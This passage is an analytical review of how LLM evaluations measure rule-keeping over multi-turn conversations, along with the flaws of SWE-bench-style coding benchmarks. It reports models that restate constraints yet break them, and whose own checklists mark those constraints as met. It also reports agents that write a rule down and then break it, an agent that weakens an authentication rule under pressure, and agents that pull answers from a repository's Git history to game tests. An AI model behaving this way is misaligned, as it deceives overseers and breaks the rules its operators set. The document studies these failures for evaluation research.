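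The graders disagreed about how serious this was. Claude Opus 4.6, the main judge, gave the proposal a 3 because it found the handling of the limit ambiguous. When Kruthof had the same model check each constraint separately, it marked the limit as violated. GPT-5.4, the independent auditor, also reported a violation.

This run illustrates restating a rule without keeping it, but it says little about the effect of pressure because the error was there before anyone asked for improvements. It also shows a flaw in the 80% threshold. After turns 2 and 4, the model gave the limit as 1,000 even in the probe, but still scored 89% because the other eight items were right. A run could therefore count as "knowing" a constraint that the model had misstated. This seldom happened in the final probes. When Kruthof had 304 of them regraded under a rule that accepted only exact reproduction, the number of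 knows-but-violates runs fell from 166 to 165.

### Small shortfalls behind a large percentage

Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded the pressure runs of all seven models. The last column gives the average share of a proposal's hard constraints that Opus marked as stretched or violated when it checked them one at a time.

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | Knows-but-violates rate, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not satisfied |
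|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

A run counts toward Llama's 93.4% if it falls short on even one constraint, so the figure doesn't show that Llama ignored its instructions almost completely. A model that stretched one of six constraints in every run would have a rate of 100% despite satisfying 83% of the constraints. The word "violates" is also too strong for most of these runs. With Opus as judge, 91.1% of them got a 3, the grade for a proposal that stretches a constraint without violating any.

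The overall grades also don't match the one-at-a-time checks well. No brief has more than eight hard constraints, so missing even one means missing at least 12.5% of them. Since Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.2% on average, at most half of its proposals can have missed one, yet Opus graded 75% of them below 4. Opus evidently deducted points for other things too. In the measles run, it also flagged the data source and a possible banned move.

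Blaming the whole rate on pressure is also a misreading, because many single-shot proposals, which the model wrote in one turn, fell short too. With GPT-5.4 grading Sonnet, and Opus grading the other models, 33.2% of single-shot proposals scored below 4, compared with 53.2% under pressure and 31.3% in the neutral condition. The extra turns alone therefore did no harm on average. For some models, the choice of judge matters more than the pressure. With GPT-5.4 as judge, Sonnet's knows-but-violates rate was already 94.7% when the user wrote only "Continue."

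Models missed budgets and other resource limits more often than any other type of constraint. Across all conditions, the judges marked resource limits as stretched or violated in 19.8% of checks, compared with 2.5% for prohibitions. The briefs contain only seven resource limits, though, and a language model sorted the constraints into types, so the ranking of types is tentative.

### Human raters found more violations

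Human labels suggest that the LLM judge was too lenient about serious breaches. Kruthof and three volunteers read 110 final proposals without knowing which model had written them or in which condition. Three people labelled every constraint in each proposal as satisfied, stretched or violated, and the middle of the three labels counted. Kruthof later excluded one proposal that came from a pilot run.

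| Condition | Proposals | Constraints stretched or violated | Proposals with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | 26 | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Neutral | 14 | 10.3% | 21.4% |
| Pressure | 41 | 24.8% | 36.6% |
| Checkpointed | 28 | 14.0% | 35.7% |

People and an LLM judge each checked the same 486 constraints one at a time. People marked 61 as not satisfied, including 27 they called outright violations. The judge marked 26 as not satisfied and called none a violation. When judging whole proposals, it missed five out of six proposals in which people saw a violation (a sensitivity of 16.7%), but it rarely flagged a compliant one (a specificity of 97.5%).

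The models' own checklists may be part of the reason. The judge saw them, but Kruthof removed them from the proposals that people read. In runs by the five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases of a stretched or violated constraint. The final checklist covered the constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223 (sometimes with a hedge), and never marked it as unmet. Models openly said they were departing from the constraint in only two final messages. If the checklists influenced the judge, its grades partly measured engagement with the constraints. Kruthof raises this possibility but did not test it by hiding the checklists from the one-at-a-time judge.

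The human labels also have problems. One rater found 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals, and another found 86 in a different set. The single-shot figure of 7.7% represents just two proposals. The rise to 36.6% under pressure is still hard to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large in only about one in 100 such comparisons.

### Two judges half a point apart

On the 1,057 single-shot and pressure runs that both judges graded, GPT-5.4's adherence grades averaged 0.535 points lower than Opus's on a five-level scale. That difference matters because most proposals got a 3 or a 4, and the knows-but-violates rate depends on which of the two they got.

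Two judges' scores can show the same average drop under pressure but give very different rates of non-compliance. Suppose a lenient judge gives ten single-shot proposals eight 4s and two 3s, and ten pressure proposals five of each. The average falls from 3.8 to 3.5, and the half of the pressure proposals that scored 3 count as non-compliant. A stricter judge gives the same single-shot proposals three 4s and seven 3s, and gives every pressure proposal a 3. Its average also falls by 0.3 points, from 3.3 to 3.0, but all of the pressure proposals count as non-compliant.

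Kruthof's results follow this pattern. Pressure lowered the average adherence grade by about a third of a point under either judge. The share of proposals with at least one clear violation also rose whoever was grading:

| Grader | Single-shot | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 26.6% |
| Human raters, smaller sample | 7.7% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with a sceptical prompt, five models | 56.6% | 76.0% |

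This is strong evidence that asking for improvements makes violations more common. Their frequency is still very uncertain, because the estimates under pressure range from 4% to 76%, and two of them come from the same model with different prompts.

With both judges, GPT-5.4 had the lowest knows-but-violates rate of the seven models, and pressure made every model's proposals more complex. The model with the highest rate depended on the judge. It was Llama when Opus was the judge and Sonnet when GPT-5.4 was.

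An earlier version of the paper reported rates from 8% to 99% and named Sonnet as the worst model. Kruthof had used GPT-5.4 to judge Sonnet and Opus to judge the other six models, so that no judge would grade a model made by its own company. This was a sensible precaution, but it gave Sonnet a stricter judge. With Opus as its judge, Sonnet's rate drops from 98.7% to 75.0%, slightly below Flash-Lite's. That figure may be too low, because Opus and Sonnet are both Anthropic models and the two judges' rates differed more for Sonnet than for any other model. Kruthof has withdrawn the claim that Sonnet was the worst.

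### An open-book test

The restatement probe doesn't test memory, because a language model receives the whole conversation again at every turn and could always copy from the brief. Even the longest conversation took up only 6.3% of the model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Correct answers to the probe rule out the explanation that the model fell short because the constraints had become inaccessible. They don't show that the constraints influenced the model while it was writing its proposal, so in that sense "knows" is too strong.

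Low scores on the probe can also be misread as forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall averaged 81.2% on its final probes because its answers had run into a length limit. When Kruthof repeated the probes with a higher limit, recall was 100%, and the model's knows-but-violates rate under pressure rose from 18% to 25% because more of its runs met the threshold for "knowing".

Six turns are also too few to show what happens in long conversations. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four older open models simple instructions, such as answering in bullet points, then inserted up to 49 turns of unrelated questions or small talk before a final test question. The models were much less likely to follow the instruction if the earlier replies had broken it, and more likely if those replies had followed it. A similar tendency to continue a pattern could explain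 why the wrong population limit in the measles run carried over from one checklist to the next.

### Reminders and warnings

If models missed constraints because they had lost track of them, a reminder should have helped. The checkpointed condition provided two, and the results were mixed:

| Model | Knows-but-violates rate under pressure | With checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 4.1% |
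| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (GPT-5.4 as judge) | 98.7% | 86.8% |

Sonnet may have benefited more than the table shows, because a length limit cut off many of its final proposals. Among those that ended normally, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20, though these groups are small and may not be typical. Human raters found violations of 9.3% of the constraints with checkpoints, down from 14.7% under plain pressure, but almost the same share of proposals contained at least one violation. Checkpoints also did little to reduce complexity.

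Kruthof tried a more specific intervention on the four models with the highest rates. GPT-5.4-mini checked the constraints after each of the first five turns, and when it found a clear violation, the program inserted a warning that named the constraint. Only Flash-Lite clearly improved, with its rate falling from 76.3% to 50.0%. The experiment used one run per brief, so it could easily have missed smaller effects on the other three.

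A reminder like this prompts the model to discuss the brief, so the model almost automatically talks more about the rule. An evaluator who counted mentions of the constraints would probably have judged the checkpoints a success for all seven models.

### Why turn 6 does not belong on the same line

For two of the models, Kruthof also had Opus grade the proposals after each of the first five turns. Under pressure, 42.1% of Flash-Lite's first proposals scored below 4 for adherence. The share jumped to 78.9% at turn 2, when the user first asked for improvements, and had reached 86.8% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1% under the same requests. Both models could reproduce nearly all of the constraints throughout.

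These lines may not extend to turn 6, which supplied the final proposals behind all the main results, because the user asked for something different at that turn. The earlier requests invited the model to develop its proposal, while the last one prescribed a set of sections, including one for two plausible alternatives the model had not chosen.

The judge also grades how seriously a proposal considers alternatives, again from 0 to 4. Between turns 5 and 6, this grade rose by 1.42 points under pressure and by 0.91 in the neutral condition, while complexity fell by 0.20 points under pressure. The models had filled in a form that asked for alternatives, but on a chart they would seem to have become more open-minded and more restrained at the last moment.

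Adherence hardly changed at turn 6, rising by 0.08 points under pressure and not at all in the neutral condition. The main comparisons between conditions are also fair with respect to format, because the single-shot request prescribed the same sections. But because the format changed between turns 5 and 6, the difference between those turns can't be read as a trend in how the models behave.

### Measuring maintenance

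To measure whether a system keeps to a rule, an evaluator has to fix the rule in advance, check the system's output against it, and count every violation. Robinette and colleagues formally define the check as a verifier that takes the output and the instruction and returns true or false. Compliance is the share of outputs for which it returns true. This works well for instructions like "never use the letter y". It is harder for a research plan, because someone has to decide what counts as a cost or a participant before the model starts writing.

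In DriftBench, 104 of the 234 hard constraints contain a number that a program can look for. But a plan can repeat that number without showing that it meets the limit, as in "this design stays within the $20,000 budget". Kruthof's checkers therefore ignore restated limits and look for the plan's own figure. In 1,335 of the 4,316 cases they examined, they found only a restatement.

Cases like these need their own label, because a plan without a cost breakdown gives no evidence of compliance. When Kruthof had Opus re-examine 50 constraints that the judges had marked as stretched or violated, Opus labelled 25 "unclear", mostly because the proposal claimed to comply without giving enough detail to check.

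The checkers agreed with the LLM judge in 96.3% of the cases where they found a figure, but this is only weak support for the judge because both marked nearly everything as satisfied. Chance alone would produce most of that agreement, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.16.

Counting every violation keeps readers from misreading the 93.4% figure. The verdict on the school study's final plan is only "over budget", but a fuller record would show that four of the six plans were over the limit, starting at turn 3, and that the excess grew from $4,000 to $13,000. For a set of runs, an evaluator can report the share of runs with any shortfall, the share of constraints missed, and the number of clear violations. To estimate the true number of clear violations, the evaluator also has to correct for the judge's errors using human labels.

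When a system takes actions as well as writing text, the evaluator can check records that the system did not write. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten test sessions to follow a prescribed procedure but, according to the logs, bypassed it every time.

In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check on a larger scale. They gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a required signature. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent had to find. In some runs, they also told the agent to keep going until the task was done. A program used the tools' logs and the final state of the server to decide whether the agent had broken the rule, and ignored everything the agent had written.

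With instructions to keep going, the agents broke rules from documents in 43.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% when the user had stated the same rule. Without those instructions, the figures were 32.2% and 4.7%. The agents had rarely missed the rule. In 98.3% of the 1,016 document-rule violations that occurred with the instructions, the agent had received the text of the rule before it started using the work tools. An LLM judge read a sample of 98 such violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The sample covered only tasks on which the agent had complied without the instructions, so the proportion might differ for violations in general.

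A log can also make a system look more obedient than it is. One of the smaller models, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools and so broke no rules on those tasks. Lee and colleagues could distinguish this inactivity from obedience because they had included versions of the tasks that permitted the same action, and gpt-oss-20b took it less often than any other model.

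## Charts that follow a score through a conversation

A single verdict on a long conversation doesn't show when things went wrong. A trajectory chart, which plots a score for every turn, should show whether a system fails immediately, declines gradually or recovers. Evaluators making one have to choose a score, a *window* (the stretch of text scored each time) and a *baseline* to compare the scores with. Any of these choices can create or hide a trend.

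The plan for the school sleep study, which had a budget limit of $20,000, gives three different lines depending on the baseline:

| Turn | Cost | Compared with the limit | Compared with the previous turn | Share of plans so far within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,000 | −$2,000 | – | 100% |
| 2 | $19,500 | −$500 | +$1,500 | 100% |
| 3 | $24,000 | +$4,000 | +$4,500 | 67% |
| 4 | $30,000 | +$10,000 | +$6,000 | 50% |
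| 5 | $33,000 | +$13,000 | +$3,000 | 40% |
| 6 | $33,000 | +$13,000 | $0 | 33% |

At turn 6 the plan is far over the limit but has stopped getting worse. The comparison with the previous turn is back at zero, which looks like a recovery on a chart. The running share is still falling, although the last two plans cost the same. A chart of three-turn averages would be even less clear. The average cost over turns 1 to 3 is $20,500, so the chart would show the plan $500 over the limit at turn 3, when it was $4,000 over.

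### A detector for a weakening rule

*I Built a Policy Drift Detector for LLM Agents*, a self-published post by the developer GnomeMan4201, describes four attempts to detect when an AI agent gradually relaxes a security rule. In the main example, the rule is that every endpoint (an address where other programs can reach a service) requires a login token. Under pressure from the user, the agent first confirms the rule, then allows exceptions, then calls authentication "recommended", and finally opens the endpoints to everyone.

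Version 1 used a small language model to score how coherently each window of the conversation followed from the one before. The score stayed flat while the agent reversed the rule, because each step followed coherently from the last. It jumped during harmless security audits, where the conversation naturally moved between subjects.

Version 2 looked for phrases from a list, each with a number for how strongly it upheld the rule. Version 3 added a comparison with the highest strength so far, shown in the last column below.

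| Turn | Phrase in the agent's reply | Strength | Fall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "all endpoints enforce" | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | "most endpoints require" | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | "recommended" | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | "without authentication" | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Version 2 scored each window on its own and had a false-positive rate of 18.5% on harmless sessions, since a code review can legitimately call something "recommended". Version 3 labelled a fall of 0.15 from the peak "degraded" and a fall of 0.30 "failure". Its false-positive rate was lower, at 12.9%, but its detection rate was only 19.4%. The word list covered only access rules, so test conversations about staff permissions and data deletion matched nothing, and their lines stayed flat at a neutral 0.50.

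The windows also included the user's messages, where the attacker was proposing the weaker rule. The final version, 3.1, scored only the assistant's words and added phrases for the two missing subjects. The developer made both changes together, so the results can't show how much each one helped.

Version 3.1 labelled 56 of the 184 windows from attack sessions "stable", 16 "degraded" and 112 "failure". Counting the last two labels as flags, it flagged 69.6% of these windows and none of the 90 from harmless control sessions. That percentage does not measure the share of attacks it detected. Some of the stable windows may come from before the agent had weakened anything, in which case the label was right. The results table covers only 274 of the 1,450 windows in the developer's labelled data.

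A bigger problem is that the word list contains phrases from the test conversations. All four phrases in the table above come from the example conversation. After version 3 missed the other two subjects, the developer added phrases from those conversations too, including "team lead approval" and "permanently purged". The detector might do much worse on an attack worded differently, and the developer acknowledges it will miss new phrasings. The list may also cause errors with negation, since "nobody gets in without authentication" contains the phrase with a strength of 0.05.

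The peak is also a weak baseline. In the actual test of the access rule, the agent's first reply scored only 0.75, so the later fall counted as "degraded" instead of "failure". An agent that ignored the rule from its first reply would have a flat line, with no peak to fall from. Even comparing an agent's replies with the operator's original rule would check only what the agent says, not whether the endpoints are open.

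### A plateau where decline was expected

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4.1 as the baseline. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the tested model, along with the user's original goal. The score at each turn is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two models give to possible next tokens.

In one task, open models rewrote a passage over eight turns. They had to use exactly three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user pushed for an increasingly chatty style. In another, models played the customers of a shop or an airline. The divergence fluctuated around a fairly steady level, although errors are usually expected to compound and make it keep growing. In the rewriting task, that level was about 15 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B version.

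A plateau can still be a poor result. An LLM judge gave the simulated customers average grades of only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 for staying consistent with their profiles and goals. Reminding the customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 raised these grades to 3.3 to 3.4 and lowered the divergence by 6% to 12%.

The baseline can also move during the conversation, because GPT-4.1 reads the same history as the model under test. If earlier replies lead both models to break a word limit, the divergence may stay low. It may be high for a model that keeps to the limit but phrases things unusually.

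Dongre and colleagues attribute the plateau to a restoring force that pulls the divergence back when it rises too far. They fitted a line to the changes between turns, with D as the divergence:

D(next) − D(now) = a + b × D(now)

A negative b means high values of D tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The average change is zero when D equals −a/b, which is taken as the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

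But unrelated random numbers also give a b of about −1. Adding D(now) to both sides turns the formula into D(next) = a + (1 + b) × D(now). When b is −1, the next value doesn't depend on the current one. A lower value usually follows a high one because most values are lower, even if nothing pulls the score down.

Stroke researchers have argued over the same statistical problem, because a patient's initial score is used to calculate their recovery. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* (Chong, Wang and Stinear, 2023) replies to critics that the correlation between the two is not false, since both versions of the formula describe the same relationship. By that reasoning, a b near −1 counts against steady accumulation, where each value builds on the last and b would be near 0, but it doesn't establish a restoring force. Eight turns also provide only seven changes to fit, and with so few points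 even accumulating noise usually gives a negative b.

The fits with reminders support the theory less well. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. For the 8B model it fell from 20.4 to 17.6, but b was −2.44. Taken literally, that value means any gap from the equilibrium changes sign and grows by 44% each turn, so the divergence would never settle.

Whether a conversation appears to level off can also depend on which score is charted. In DriftBench, Kruthof found that one model's adherence levelled off after turn 2 under pressure, while proposals kept getting more complex.

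### A score that moves only one way

The Intent Drift Score, from the workshop paper *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, combines signals about meaning, structure and timing to track how far a conversation has moved from what the user wanted. The score is *prefix-monotone*, which means adding turns can move it in only one direction.

In one of Dongre and colleagues' examples, Llama 3.1 8B exceeds a word limit at turns 2 and 3, then returns to it at turn 4 after a reminder. A chart of word counts would rise and then fall, but the formula for the Intent Drift Score doesn't allow the score to fall. This is reasonable for an alarm that should stay on after a problem, but it means that the lack of a recovery on the score's chart doesn't show that the model failed to recover.

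The paper reports a correlation above 0.82 between the score and human ratings. Some of that correlation could come from turn order alone. If people tend to rate later turns as further off course, any score that only rises will correlate with their ratings, and so will the turn number. Comparing how well the score and the turn number each predict the ratings would show how much the score adds.

### Three judges for every point

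When an LLM judge supplies the score, some of the line's movement comes from the judge. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three judges to measure whether models gave in to repeated harmful requests over up to ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each graded every reply from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the chart shows the median. The judges saw only the current reply, so they could not base a grade on earlier rounds.

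The judges agreed about clear compliance. Most of their disagreements were over whether to give a 1 or a 2, where a 2 means a refusal that acknowledges the topic or offers an alternative. One reply received a 1, a 2 and a 1. A small movement at the bottom of the chart may therefore come from how the judges read the scale, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

The three judges were also the models under test, so one judge always graded its own replies. The median offers some protection, because it can't fall outside the range of the other two grades. If those two judges agree, the third has no influence. But if one gives a 1 and the other a 2, the model's own grade decides the result, and the judges disagreed most over those two grades. Owiredu-Ashley had only 15 conversations, too few to measure whether the judges favoured themselves. Judges from outside the test would avoid the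 problem.

### What to ask of a chart

Readers should check whose words a chart scores. For example, Dongre and colleagues' customer-service results are about models playing customers, so they are only indirect evidence about assistants.

The meaning of a change in score depends on the baseline. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the model's default character as the baseline. Its chart tracks the model's internal state along a direction that separates this character from others, averaged over the tokens in each turn. Llama 3.3 70B moved away from its default as it talked to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. But a change of character is not always harmful. The score also varies with the topic. The Decoder reports that models stayed stable in conversations about coding and drifted in therapy-like and philosophical ones. An average over all conversations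 therefore depends on how many of each kind the sample contains.

The number of conversations remaining at each turn also matters. *ADVERSA* ended a conversation once the model complied, which happened three times in round 1 and once in round 2. From round 3 on, the average covered only the 11 conversations in which the model had not complied. The average would have fallen even if no model had become stricter, because the conversations with the most compliant replies had ended. Owiredu-Ashley also saw refusals become firmer within the remaining conversations, which the loss of the other four doesn't explain.

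In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) ended each conversation after three failures in a row. Half the conversations were over by about turn 15 for the best models and turn 10 for the others. GPT-5 followed every instruction in 72.9% of all its turns, but its success rate averaged across conversations was 66.4%. The first figure is higher because successful conversations last longer and so contribute more turns. If one conversation has 17 successes in 20 turns and another fails its first three turns and ends, the pooled rate is 17 out of 23, or 74%, while the average of the two conversations' rates, 85% and 0%, is 42.5%.

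One solution is to plot the risk of failure at each turn among the conversations that have not yet failed. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1 and 16 of the remaining 80 fail at turn 2. The number of failures falls, but the risk stays at 20%. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this approach for nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges to their answer. Abrupt changes between the user's messages raised the risk of a wrong answer, but a large total of such changes went with a lower risk. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. The conversations that last through many changes may also have been less prone to failure from the start.

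Finally, the task may have changed midway. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Users Change Their Minds*, using 125 tasks with checkable results. The average score was 0.778 when the user stated the whole task at once, 0.734 when the user did so and then spent many turns confirming that nothing had changed, and 0.469 when the user reached the same task through revisions and withdrawn requests. Length alone accounted for little of the drop to 0.469, though on a chart all of it might look like the effect of a long conversation.

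*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports a similar loss when users added details, revised them or switched tasks. GPT 5.5's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such changes. These are real failures, because both studies graded the answer against the user's final request. A scorer that grades against the first request can also record failures that never happened. If a user asks for a restaurant in New York and then changes the location to Brooklyn, the score will fall when the model follows the change.

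## Code graded by tests: SWE-bench Verified and its successors

Code seems the easiest output to grade automatically, because a scorer can run it and check whether it passes its tests, however long or polished it is. For about eighteen months, AI companies mainly used SWE-bench Verified to report their models' coding ability. This benchmark uses tests to grade repairs to real software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026, recommending a replacement that lasted five months.

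### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The original SWE-bench dates from 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an *issue*, a user's bug report or feature request. Someone later resolved the issue with a *pull request*, a proposed code change, which the project's maintainers merged.

The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The scorer applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests passed on the old code and must still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. A patch counts as a solution only if every test in both sets passes, and the model's score is the percentage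 of problems it solves.

Suppose a shop's software has a function, `parse_price`, that turns text into a number. It works on "45" but crashes on "1,200", and a user reports the bug. The developer fixes it by writing a helper function, `strip_commas`, that removes every comma. An evaluator could test whether `parse_price` turns "1,200" into 1200, or test `strip_commas` directly.

| Patch | Fixes the bug | Test of "1,200" | Test of `strip_commas` |
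|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every comma inside `parse_price` | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Removes only the first comma | No | Pass | Fail |
| Copies the developer's fix | Yes | Pass | Pass |

The test of `strip_commas` is too narrow because it rejects the first patch, which is correct but lacks a function that the issue never mentioned. The test of "1,200" is too loose because it accepts a patch that still crashes on "1,200,000".

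A patch copied from the project's real fix works, but it is no evidence that the model could have fixed the bug itself. The model might have seen the project's later code in training or found the fix in the repository's Git history, which records past changes. Copying helps most when a test is too narrow and accepts only the names used in the real fix, since the copied patch already has them.

### An audit of the hardest problems

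OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable subset of the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500 after removing those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of the remaining problems were flawed. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) says the scores came to appear regularly in launch posts, sales decks and companies' plans for adopting AI.

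By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Of these, 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that checked for something the description didn't mention, and 7 had other faults.

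One of the narrow tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another problem, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests check for all three fixes even though the description covers only one bug.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems where flaws were most likely and found 82 of them flawed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the 500 problems, and the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may contain more. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model might solve some of them and score higher.

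The choice of sample also made it hard to find overly loose tests. Such tests accept wrong patches, so they are more likely to occur in problems that models consistently pass.

### Fixes that the models had seen

OpenAI's other reason for withdrawing the benchmark was contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the software in question. It was added in 4.1.

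OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 had the original fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. One language model graded how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not told the models too much.

All three models reproduced details of some fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 received a hint about avoiding a database query when the username is missing, and its answer contained the original fix, including a check for a missing password that was not in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

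This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many problems were affected, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may not use it when working on the problem. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress therefore goes further than its published evidence. The case for withdrawal was still good, because the score differences between leading models had become small compared with the share of flawed problems.

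### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

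METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

After the adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% comes from a sample of 47, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But METR's figures imply that the gap would still exceed 15 points if the true rate were 55%.

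The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code, which means the tests were too loose. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with quality and conventions. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

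METR told the maintainers not to object to missing tests, which made the study more lenient towards the models. The review was less realistic than a normal one because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks. There is also weak evidence that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

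The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Differences in sampling may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, while METR's patches came partly from weaker models, which more often fail because their code is wrong.

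### The answer in the repository's history

When OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the data company Scale AI with 1,865 longer and more complex problems. According to Scale Labs, the 731 public problems come only from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. Scale hoped this would deter companies from training on them. Another 276 problems come from private code.

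In May 2026 the company Datacurve released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, together with an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. If this means that the tests accept 8% of wrong patches and reject 25% of correct ones, a model that really solves 60% of the problems would score 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 8%, or 48.2%. One that really solves 80% would score 61.6%, so a real difference of 20 points would shrink to 13.4.

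Datacurve also found agents reading the answers. SWE-Bench Pro's *containers*, the isolated environments in which agents work, included each project's full Git history, which contained the original fix. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve labelled such runs "CHEATED". AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk about DeepSWE gives the rates at which models tried to recover a fix from the history: 25% for Claude Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and zero for GPT models.

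These are rates of attempts, and the summary doesn't give the number of runs or how many attempts succeeded, so they can't be subtracted from Claude's scores. An agent that finds the finished fix in a project's history gets a higher score without showing that it can write one. That is gaming whether or not the agent broke a stated rule, though it isn't clearly cheating in the ordinary sense, since programmers often consult a project's history to understand a bug.

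Other evaluators have tried to close this route. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version that hides the history from the agent and blocks access to GitHub, though the centre warns that its fixes may not be complete. DeepSWE avoids the problem because, as Epoch AI explains, its 113 tasks are original and their solutions were never added to the public projects. Its hand-written checks test what the program does rather than requiring a particular implementation.

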